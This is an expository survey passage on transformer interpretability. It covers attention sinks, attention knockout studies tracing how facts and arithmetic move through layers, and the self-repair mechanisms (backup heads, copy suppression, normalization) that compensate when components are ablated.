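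In Llama 2 7B, heads contributed more often in the lower layers than in the upper ones. Between the first few and last few layers, attention and MLP blocks added almost nothing to one group of states. Nearly all of these states were at the first period in a text. This happened even when the period only marked an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Later positions still attended heavily to that period.

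### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives much attention but passes on little information. In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token, but in Llama 2 the first period in the input is also an example. Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. If it attends to a position with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

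*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's hidden state has an unusually large norm, while its keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The token attracts attention because its key is nearly aligned with other positions' queries, which makes up for the key's small norm. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes the first token a convenient target for attention, because every later position can attend to it and its own state never receives information from another token.

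Sinks may help the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they slow the mixing of information, so that a change to one token spreads less and states remain more stable. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, the sink moves from step to step but always has the smallest norm.

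Sinks are a serious problem for rollout and flow, which count attention to a sink as information received. Measures based on vector lengths largely avoid this, although Arras and colleagues found that even ALTI-Logit gives high importance to Llama's beginning-of-text token. Some sinks may also hold real information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, cites an analysis arguing that sinks encode global information that affects the output. A text's first token cannot summarize what follows, so such a summary would have to be at a later sink.

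### Weights against interventions

Critics of attention-based explanations have shown that very different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions. Defenders reply, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, that an attention pattern can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. Testing whether it is the right one requires an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early ablations in which removing heads with high average attention weights barely affected performance, while less conspicuous heads proved critical. A model can also attend to the right information without using it correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a model attends to the right part of an image but describes it wrongly.

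Rollout is still used, especially for images, with mixed results. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it did much better than a random ranking on a deletion test with one set of images. On another set, it did worse than RISE, which doesn't use attention weights. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applied rollout to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest attention connections. About 48% of the weight rollout assigned between different positions went to pairs whose direct connection the model had removed. Information can travel between such positions indirectly, but the resulting maps covered less of the skin, where the pulse is visible.

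A recent method traces reasoning instead of single predictions. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, represent each token of a worked solution as one point and connect it to every later token. The strength W(i, k) of a connection is the average attention from token k back to token i. Many connections lead to text that has no bearing on the answer, so the method, FlowTracer, first computes how strongly each token connects to the answer through all later tokens:

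h(i) = Σ W(i, k) h(k), summed over all k > i, with h = 1 for tokens in the answer

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) h(k) / h(i)

Suppose token i has a connection of strength 0.2 to a token with h = 0.5 and one of strength 0.4 to a dead end with h = 0. Then h(i) is 0.1, and the new strengths are 1 and 0, so all the flow leaving token i goes toward the answer. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question through the reweighted connections and records how much passes through each token.

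Dong and colleagues checked this on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They used a form of attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions, to stop 20% of the tokens from passing information forward. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed the model's answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the tokens with the least flow. This suggests that the flow scores can identify positions that affect the answer. However, more than half of the answers stayed the same even when the highest-flow tokens were blocked, perhaps because the model could get the same information elsewhere.

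It is less clear whether these tokens matter because of the information they pass on. Many are punctuation marks and line breaks, which might serve as summaries or as attention sinks, and FlowTracer cannot distinguish the two because it does not use value vectors. Blocking a sink forces heads to attend elsewhere, which could disrupt the model even if the sink held no information. The knockout test also does not compare these tokens with those that receive the most attention.

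Dong and colleagues gave extra weight during reinforcement learning to the 40% of tokens with the most information flow, which raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. Choosing tokens by their attention scores alone raised it to 41.3%. Tracing paths to the answer therefore seems more useful than raw attention alone, at least for deciding which tokens to weight more heavily.

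## Following a fact or a number through the network

Blocking the connection between two positions at a few layers and checking whether the model gives the same answer is a more direct test than inspecting attention weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses this method to trace how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

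### Attention knockout

Attention knockout sets the attention score s(i, j) for one pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns minus infinity into an attention weight of 0, so position i copies nothing from position j in that layer.

The other weights then grow, because they still have to add up to 1, so the last position receives more from the remaining positions. If it gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three positions and a researcher blocks the first, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

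Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to a chosen group of positions. They did this across a window of neighboring layers (nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J) and repeated the test with the window around each layer in turn. For each window, they measured the relative change in the probability of the token the model had originally predicted. A fall from 0.8 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%.

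Information can still get past the block if it moved before the window begins or travels through a third position. A large drop therefore shows that the model needed the direct connection at those layers, but information may still have moved when the drop is small.

### Three steps to a fact

Geva and colleagues used 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J that the models had completed correctly. Each query has a subject, such as "Beats Music", and a relation, expressed by the remaining tokens. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

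Most of the subject information comes from the subject's last token, the only subject token whose state can reflect the whole name. GPT-2 XL usually made the same prediction when all the other subject positions were blocked. When the last token was blocked and another subject position was left open, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%.

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this state and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose from layer to layer, to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while removing the output of attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLP blocks thus seem to add many facts about the subject to its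 state. When the subject comes first, as in the Beats Music query, they add these facts without any information about the question, because the causal mask hides later tokens.

Finally, the model extracts the requested fact. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, the output of at least one attention block at the last position ranked the predicted token first under the logit lens. This happened mainly in the layers where blocking the subject hurt the prediction most. The same token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads select one attribute rather than simply passing on whatever is most prominent there. They apparently do this with the help of the relation information that has already reached the last position.

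Some heads also supply part of the fact from their own weights. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix maps one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Such a head may write information that was not in the state it read, so its output is closer to a transformation of that state than to a copy of it.

The 60% figure overstates the importance of the subject, because the subject often includes the first token of the text, which is usually an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop was 40%. The effect also depends on how many layers are blocked. Blocking the relation tokens at only one layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, which suggests that the relation moves at several layers and that the model can do without any one of these transfers.

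### Memorized phrases

GPT-2 XL moves information to the last position around layers 10 to 15 when it completes a memorized phrase, but not until around layer 30 when it recalls a fact. These estimates come from a small experiment with about 40 prompts, which added noise to one token's embedding and then restored the original state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the noised token's state brought back the right completion in lower layers, while restoring the last position's state did so in higher layers. The information moves roughly where the effective position changes from the noised token to the last one.

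| Type of text | Example, with the completion at the end | Layers of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized string | .co.uk | 7 to 13 |
| Memorized English phrase | Make America Great Again | 15 to 22 |
| Fact | The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff | 25 to 35 |

This fits the three-step account. A fact about Wales can't be copied until the MLP blocks have added it to the state, while the start of a familiar string may be enough by itself. Memorized idioms differ from facts in a similar way, because early layers already rank the right last word first and upper layers only make the model more confident.

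But the types of prompt also differ in other ways. GPT-2 XL finds memorized phrases easier, and they tend to have fewer tokens between the noised token and the end of the prompt. This distance made little or no difference in the few prompts that tested it, but the effect of difficulty is harder to separate from the effect of prompt type.

### Facts in newer and different models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the outline of this account the canonical picture, with some refinements. Several mechanisms add up to produce the answer, and researchers have separated the relation from the subject at the last position and transplanted it into other prompts. The role of the early MLP blocks generalizes less well across models. In Qwen-based models, early attention blocks contribute more than MLP blocks to recall at the subject's last token, according to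 *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

The transfer from the subject does not depend on standard attention. Mamba is a family of language models in which each layer keeps a running memory z and updates it at every token:

z(t) = A(t) z(t−1) + B(t) u(t)

y(t) = C(t) z(t)

Here u(t) is the input at position t, y(t) is the output, and A(t) determines how much of the old memory remains. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly shows that the output at position i is a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point. The weight of the input at position j is

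M(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) · … · A(j+1) · B(j)

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set the weight M(i, j) to zero for chosen pairs of positions. Mamba has no softmax over these weights, so the others stay the same. They used 672 facts that every model they compared had completed correctly, and blocked the connections in nine layers at a time. Blocking the path from the subject to the last position in layers a little above the middle of the model made the right answer much less likely in both generations of Mamba, as it did in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

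The models differ more in when they use the relation tokens. GPT-2 needs them in the earliest layers, but the Mamba models depend on them only in later layers, so the relation does not always arrive first. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports a flow closer to that of transformers, where blocking non-subject tokens in the early middle layers causes drops of up to 50%. That study hid a token from all later positions instead of only the last one. The two results would be compatible if relation tokens first exchange information among themselves and the last position reads them later.

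Endy and colleagues also compared parts of the memory that decay at different rates. If A keeps 99% of a feature at each token, about 90% is left after ten tokens, but if A keeps half, about 0.1% is left. Blocking the slowest-decaying third of the features had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect.

Knockouts can mislead because they can evidently change an answer without depriving the model of information it needs. In Mamba-1, preventing the last position from reading its own input in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right token to nearly 1, even when it had been low. Endy and colleagues could not explain this result.

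Removing the causal mask changes the order of the steps again. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so the subject's state can include the relation from the start. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied one such model, LLaDA-8B, by hiding the subject and then restoring its original states. They scored the result from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (full recovery of the answer's probability). The first attention block moves the relation into the subject's position. When the subject's position can attend only to the relation tokens in that block, the block still has 84% of its normal effect.

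From then until about layer 24, restoring the subject's states gave scores of 0.7 to 0.9, while restoring the position of the missing answer had almost no effect. This pattern reversed at layers 25 to 28. The fact therefore stays in the subject's column for most of the model, then moves to the answer's position within a few late layers.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether early and late states in the subject's column are redundant copies of each other. Restoring layers 0 to 8 gave a score of 0.946, and restoring layers 18 to 25 gave 1.012. But when they restored the early layers and held the late ones at their damaged values, the score was only 0.019. Restoring either set is therefore sufficient, but the early states work only through the late ones, as expected if the information is copied forward from layer to layer.

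### Adding numbers

Adding numbers can take even less communication between positions. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the minimum that Llama-3-8B needs to solve problems of the form A + B + C in a single step.

They first prevented the positions from exchanging numbers in the lower layers by replacing the state at each position after the first 15 layers with an average over many other sums that had the same token there. The average preserves the number at that position and the fact that the text is a sum, but removes information about the other numbers. This barely affected accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when they extended it to a 16th layer.

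Next, they restricted attention in the remaining 17 layers. All positions except the last could attend only to themselves and to the beginning-of-text token. The last position could read the others only in layers 15 and 16, counting from 0. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it normally solves.

This shows that the two layers are sufficient, but the intact model might also move the numbers in other layers. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore blocked the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time, in the otherwise intact model. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on all the arithmetic tasks they tried, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Unlike the transfers of the relation in GPT-2 XL, these transfers have no adequate substitute.

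Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers, and the model kept 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. Among the remaining five, one head attends mainly to A, one to B and one to C. The answer becomes readable with the logit lens only around layer 24, so the last position has all three numbers for about seven layers before the sum appears. The model does not need to compute A + B at an earlier position and then copy the result.

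The same two layers are not enough for sums in other forms. On short word problems about cookies and on Python programs, the restricted model solved at most 2% of the problems the full model could solve. Pythia-6.9B needed seven transfer layers and GPT-J needed eight, and even then they solved only 62% and 65%, respectively, of the two-number additions they normally get right.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating attention in only layer 0 of Llama 3.2-3B led to wrong answers in 95.7% of cases. This seems to conflict with the long delay in the lower layers before numbers are transferred, but the ablation also removes what all arithmetic problems have in common, which Mamidanna and colleagues' averages preserve. Early attention may be essential for recognizing the task without moving any particular number. Ablating attention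 after layer 19 had limited effects, which fits a transfer that ends around the middle of the model.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar delay in the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B. They applied the logit lens at the last position after every block. The first number was the top token after some attention block in 49% of problems, and the second in 45%, at layer 21 on average. For larger sums, the answer began to appear only around layers 35 to 40, and it usually became the top token in the final layer.

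In 64% of problems, only one of the two numbers ever became the top token, although the model needs both. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the other number is present in a less explicit form. If so, counting the lens's top tokens would miss many of the copies.

### Damaged inputs

The timing of a transfer also matters when part of the input is wrong. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models give the right answer even when some words or numbers in the prompt have been changed. They trained two small transformers without MLP blocks, one with four layers and one with ten, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The training sequences contained no errors. In the tests, Garg and Beck replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong numbers.

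They then ran the model on the corrupted sequence and patched in states from the uncorrupted one, either at the corrupted positions or at the clean ones. They measured the average change in the right answer's logit per patched position. In layer 0 of the ten-layer model, the effect was about 20 times as large at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By layers 3 to 4, clean positions had the larger effect, and patching corrupted positions had almost none. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from patching the final position, where it was 17 times as large as at the other clean positions.

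Suppose the sequence is 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, where the 0 has replaced a 6. In the earliest layers, the states at "8" and "10" are almost the same as in the undamaged run, so patching them changes little. Restoring the 6 at the third position does help, because heads have not yet copied information from there to later positions. By layer 4 they have, so restoring the 6 is too late, but patching the later positions replaces the damaged information they received. This reversal suggests that the model has made most of the copies that matter by layers 3 to 4.

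The size of the effect does not show whether the model has repaired anything, because Garg and Beck averaged absolute changes, which treats harmful and helpful changes alike. A small effect at a clean position may also just mean that the state there is the same in both runs.

No single layer seems essential to the recovery. With 30% of the numbers set to zero, the ten-layer model was right 67% of the time. Making all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every available position reduced accuracy only to 65%, averaged over the ten layers. This test could still miss an essential layer, because heads with equal attention still copy information and the average could hide a larger drop from one layer.

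Garg and Beck found the same shift from corrupted to clean positions in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The models answered questions about science, common sense and short passages. The patching tests used prompts with misspelled or replaced words, because deleting or adding words would have misaligned the positions. The depth of the crossover varied by task.

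The final position also shows whether recovery has worked. In the ten-layer model, the damaged and undamaged runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 there when the model answered correctly. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Failures also involved a less predictable response to the damage. If e is the difference between the two states and g is the right answer's logit, a straight-line approximation predicts

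g(x + αe) ≈ g(x) + α ∇g(x) · e

At α = 1, which adds the full damage, this prediction's error in the last layer was six to eight times as large for failures as for successes.

In the five language models, a probe on the final position's state after the first layer predicted failure with an average score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The test pooled prompts with different amounts of damage, so the probe may partly have detected the amount of damage. Training on damaged sequences made recovery much more reliable. After training with half the numbers corrupted, the ten-layer model stayed above 50% accuracy until 90% of the numbers were wrong, whereas before it did so only until 40% were wrong. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences hardly changed.

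### After the transfer

Changing a fact too late in the network has no effect, just like restoring a number too late. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models for the capital of Italy. At one layer, they replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the state was replaced at layers up to a certain point, but still answered "Rome" when it was replaced in the top third of the layers.

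Replacing the states at all previous positions with random vectors in roughly the top 30% of layers also did not reduce the models' accuracy on 194 questions about capitals. A probe at "Italy" could probably still identify the country in these layers, since most tokens remain fairly easy to read from their own states in Llama-2-7b, one of the three models. But changing that state would no longer change the answer, because the last position already contains the information needed for it.

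Arithmetic is a partial exception. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, could handle random vectors only in the top 10% of layers. This seems at odds with Llama-3-8B, which needs nothing from the numbers after layer 16. But the random vectors also replaced the state of the first token, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to the beginning-of-text token severely damaged Llama-3-8B's performance. Llemma may have failed because it lost the first token as an attention sink, rather than because it still needed the numbers.

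However, the model processes each new token it generates from the first layer up, so the lower layers can copy information from "Italy" again, this time to the new token's position. This may be why longer outputs were less robust. On news summaries, random vectors substantially lowered the scores of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

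## Backup components and self-repair

Deleting an attention head that writes the answer into the last position should cost the model at least what the head contributed, and more if later components depend on the head's output. Often it costs much less. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5.0, of which one head contributes 2.0. Without the head, the logit should be 3.0 or lower, but it turns out to be 4.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair by subtracting the change in the head's direct contribution from the change in the logit:

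self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect contribution = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Two quite different mechanisms could produce these numbers:

| Contribution to the logit | Spare, intact model | Spare, head removed | Counterforce, intact model | Counterforce, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A second component | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
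| Total | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

A second component can compensate for an ablated attention head in two ways. It can act as a backup that takes over the head's function, or it can normally subtract part of what the head writes and stop when the head is removed. The combined output of the two components is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring what the second component contributes in the intact model.

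### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the last position in GPT-2 small. They knocked out the three known name movers at once and were surprised that the right name's lead over the other name shrank by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged model to find the heads that now affected the answer directly. They called the eight most influential heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much as name movers do. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both. The last two mainly copied "John", one from its first mention and one from its second.

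The knockout removes the copy of "Mary" that the name movers write at the last position, but the name is still readable at its own position, and any head that attends there can copy it again. So the model has another way to retrieve the name rather than a second copy already at the last position.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible for the backup components, because a model trained with dropout has to work even when some of its parts are switched off.

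### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP block at the last position with its output on other prompts, using 15 of these to average out noise. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the top token's logit by less than the block had contributed directly.

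In examples from McGrath and colleagues, removing an attention block such as the one in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Later MLP blocks, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

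In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks accounted for more of the response when the removed block was in a later layer, and for almost all of it after an ablation in layer 23.

The MLP response is the loss of an opposing effect. The growth in layer 20 looks more like a backup component taking over, but the experiment treated each attention block as a unit, and a block's total would also rise if one of its heads stopped subtracting from it.

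### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, by replacing each head's output on ordinary text with its output on unrelated text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. After a given head was removed, the rest of the model sometimes made up for almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case the prediction improved.

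Even heads in the last layer of Pythia showed self-repair. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer receive the same input, so no other component comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalization does, which divides the state by a number S proportional to its length. If S′ is this number after the ablation, the logit of the right token changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect contribution

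Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it makes the state slightly shorter, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged.

States tend to shrink in this way because the output of a head that strongly supports the right token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the state. Replacing the output of one head in Pythia-160M with output from unrelated text shortened the state on 91% of the selected tokens, and replacing it with zero shortened the state on all of them. Zero ablation can even raise the logit of a right token that the head had supported.

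Across many layers, normalization compensated for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

Some of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in later MLP blocks that had been opposing the head, as in the opening example. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block made up for 10% of one head's contribution by itself in more than 40% of cases.

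The neurons that contribute to self-repair differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes largely canceled out, so opposing neurons don't fully explain the repair.

### Copy suppression

GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary sentence includes two heads that attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) showed that one of them, L10H7 in the eleventh layer, mainly prevents the model from repeating words on ordinary text.

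In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love" at the last position because the word has already appeared. L10H7 forms its query from the resulting residual stream, and the query matches the key at the earlier "love". The head therefore attends there, and its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", whereas a copying head would raise it. This makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

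Both steps are visible in the weights. McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token's output direction and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. In 84.7% of cases, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits fall the most.

To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, they kept only the part of its output that suppresses the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions as measured by KL divergence, but only 45% as measured by the absolute change in the model's loss.

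In the Mary sentence, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes this ablation caused in each later component's contribution to the right name's lead. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

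In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup name movers attend less to the names and the negative heads attend more. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads copy "Mary" more strongly and the negative heads suppress it less. What these heads respond to in the name movers' output is less clear, because the output direction for "Mary" had little effect on self-repair in a further test.

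The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered the logit of a repeated token, the other negative head, L11H10 in the last layer, has less to suppress. Removing L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 suppress more.

Copy suppression is useful even when no component has been ablated. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident in its predictions, but L10H7 makes it less so. McDougall and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason such heads form. If so, self-repair is a by-product of a head whose function is to counteract the others. Similar heads exist in models trained without dropout and, in weaker form, in Llama 2.

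### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation in general exposes a self-repair response that was already there in the intact model, rather than activating a new one. A deletion gives just two measurements, before and after, and these can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

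They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with the average m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

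λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the neuron to its value on the partner statement. Suppose the neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 is a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which on the true statement is a dose of −2 and moves the neuron past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. This may partly explain why self-repair looks so noisy.

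Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right verdict at different doses. A unit is a single neuron or a single direction in the weights of a head or MLP block. Its contribution E is the drop in the right verdict's lead when the unit takes its value from the partner statement, with the core's dose set by the same rule on both statements. For doses between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line, which the paper calls an affine law:

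E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the unit's response to it. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 units with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Three units from Mistral-7B show what the slopes mean, with contributions calculated from the fitted lines:

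| Unit | Core intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Counterweight, layer 22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Relay, layer 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The layer 31 unit is a counterforce in the sense of the opening example. It lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.79 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.39 once the core's signal is gone. The layer 22 unit supports the right verdict in the intact model and supports it more when the core is weakened, so it behaves like a small spare. A negative slope therefore does not show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. According to the fitted lines, about 40 of the 52 counterweights oppose it there, some by only a few thousandths of a logit.

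The weights are some evidence that these responses are built in. Units whose input directions align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.73). But this alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

Calling the straight-line relationship a "law" overstates the evidence. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the held-out doses of ½ and −½. A curve passing exactly through the fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error at those held-out doses. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional, but slightly curved, and it levels off beyond −1. The average over hundreds of statements could also look like a gradual slope even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement.

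The study also covers only one task, with a verdict at a single position, and only units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict the much larger figure from Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a head shortens the state, while replacing a neuron's value with its value from a partner statement doesn't necessarily do so.

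Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. The intervention could reach ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the law: L10H7, five backup name movers and the third name mover. All seven had negative slopes, and L10H7's, at −0.89, was seven times as steep as the next. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that all seven are counterweights, but these heads behave in two different ways. The third name mover raises the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, so its negative slope means it helps more when the other two are weakened.

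L11H10 was an exception because its response fell and then rose. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the two name movers, L11H10's response became a straight line too, as expected if it depends on what L10H7 has already suppressed. The result is somewhat fragile because it rests on only ten heads. Leaving out the measurement at a dose of 1 makes two of the reachable heads fail the test, while one head that the intervention cannot reach passes it.

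### Searching for backups after the main heads are gone

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is indistinguishable, by ablation, from a head that is irrelevant to the task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head's importance twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads:

score = (effect of ablating the head without the primary heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

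The effect is the size of the change in the model's output distribution when a head is ablated. If ablating a backup changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1.2 after the primary heads are ablated, its score is 1.1. A head with the same effect in both cases scores 0. A counterforce whose effect shrinks once the primary heads are ablated scores below 0, so the method is suited to finding backups but not released counterforces.

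Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small. They used the three name movers as the primary heads and the eight documented backups as the targets among 141 candidates. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.603, and the best alternative that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

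The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the original researchers had identified the backups by their influence after the same knockout. But measuring only after the knockout gave an AUC of at most 0.767, so comparing the model before and after it adds something. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave only 0.40, so the backups become more important in response to losing the name movers in particular. Holding normalization fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalization cannot explain the result.

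The top of the ranking includes more non-backups than the AUC suggests. Average precision, which is higher when the backups are ranked first, was 0.557, compared with about 0.06 expected by chance.

In the same experiments, the backups added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' contribution rose to 1.68, and the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they held the backups' outputs at their intact values, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution accounts for part of the repair.

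Removing two components together also distinguishes the cases in the opening example. If the second component is a spare, removing both lowers the logit to 3.0, but if it is a counterforce, the logit stays at 4.4. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group separately, as expected if the backups are spares.

Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, induction heads chosen by the method explained more of the model's response to losing its primary heads than randomly chosen heads did. The method's choices explained more than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

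### Spares and counterforces

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that an ablation can activate, while Ahmad and colleagues deny that an ablation activates anything. Measurements of the backups in GPT-2 small partly support both views. The backups already add 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they are not dormant, and their contribution grows step by step as more name movers are removed. But a head that always responds can still be a spare. Unlike a counterforce, these heads support "Mary" before the ablation and support it more afterward.

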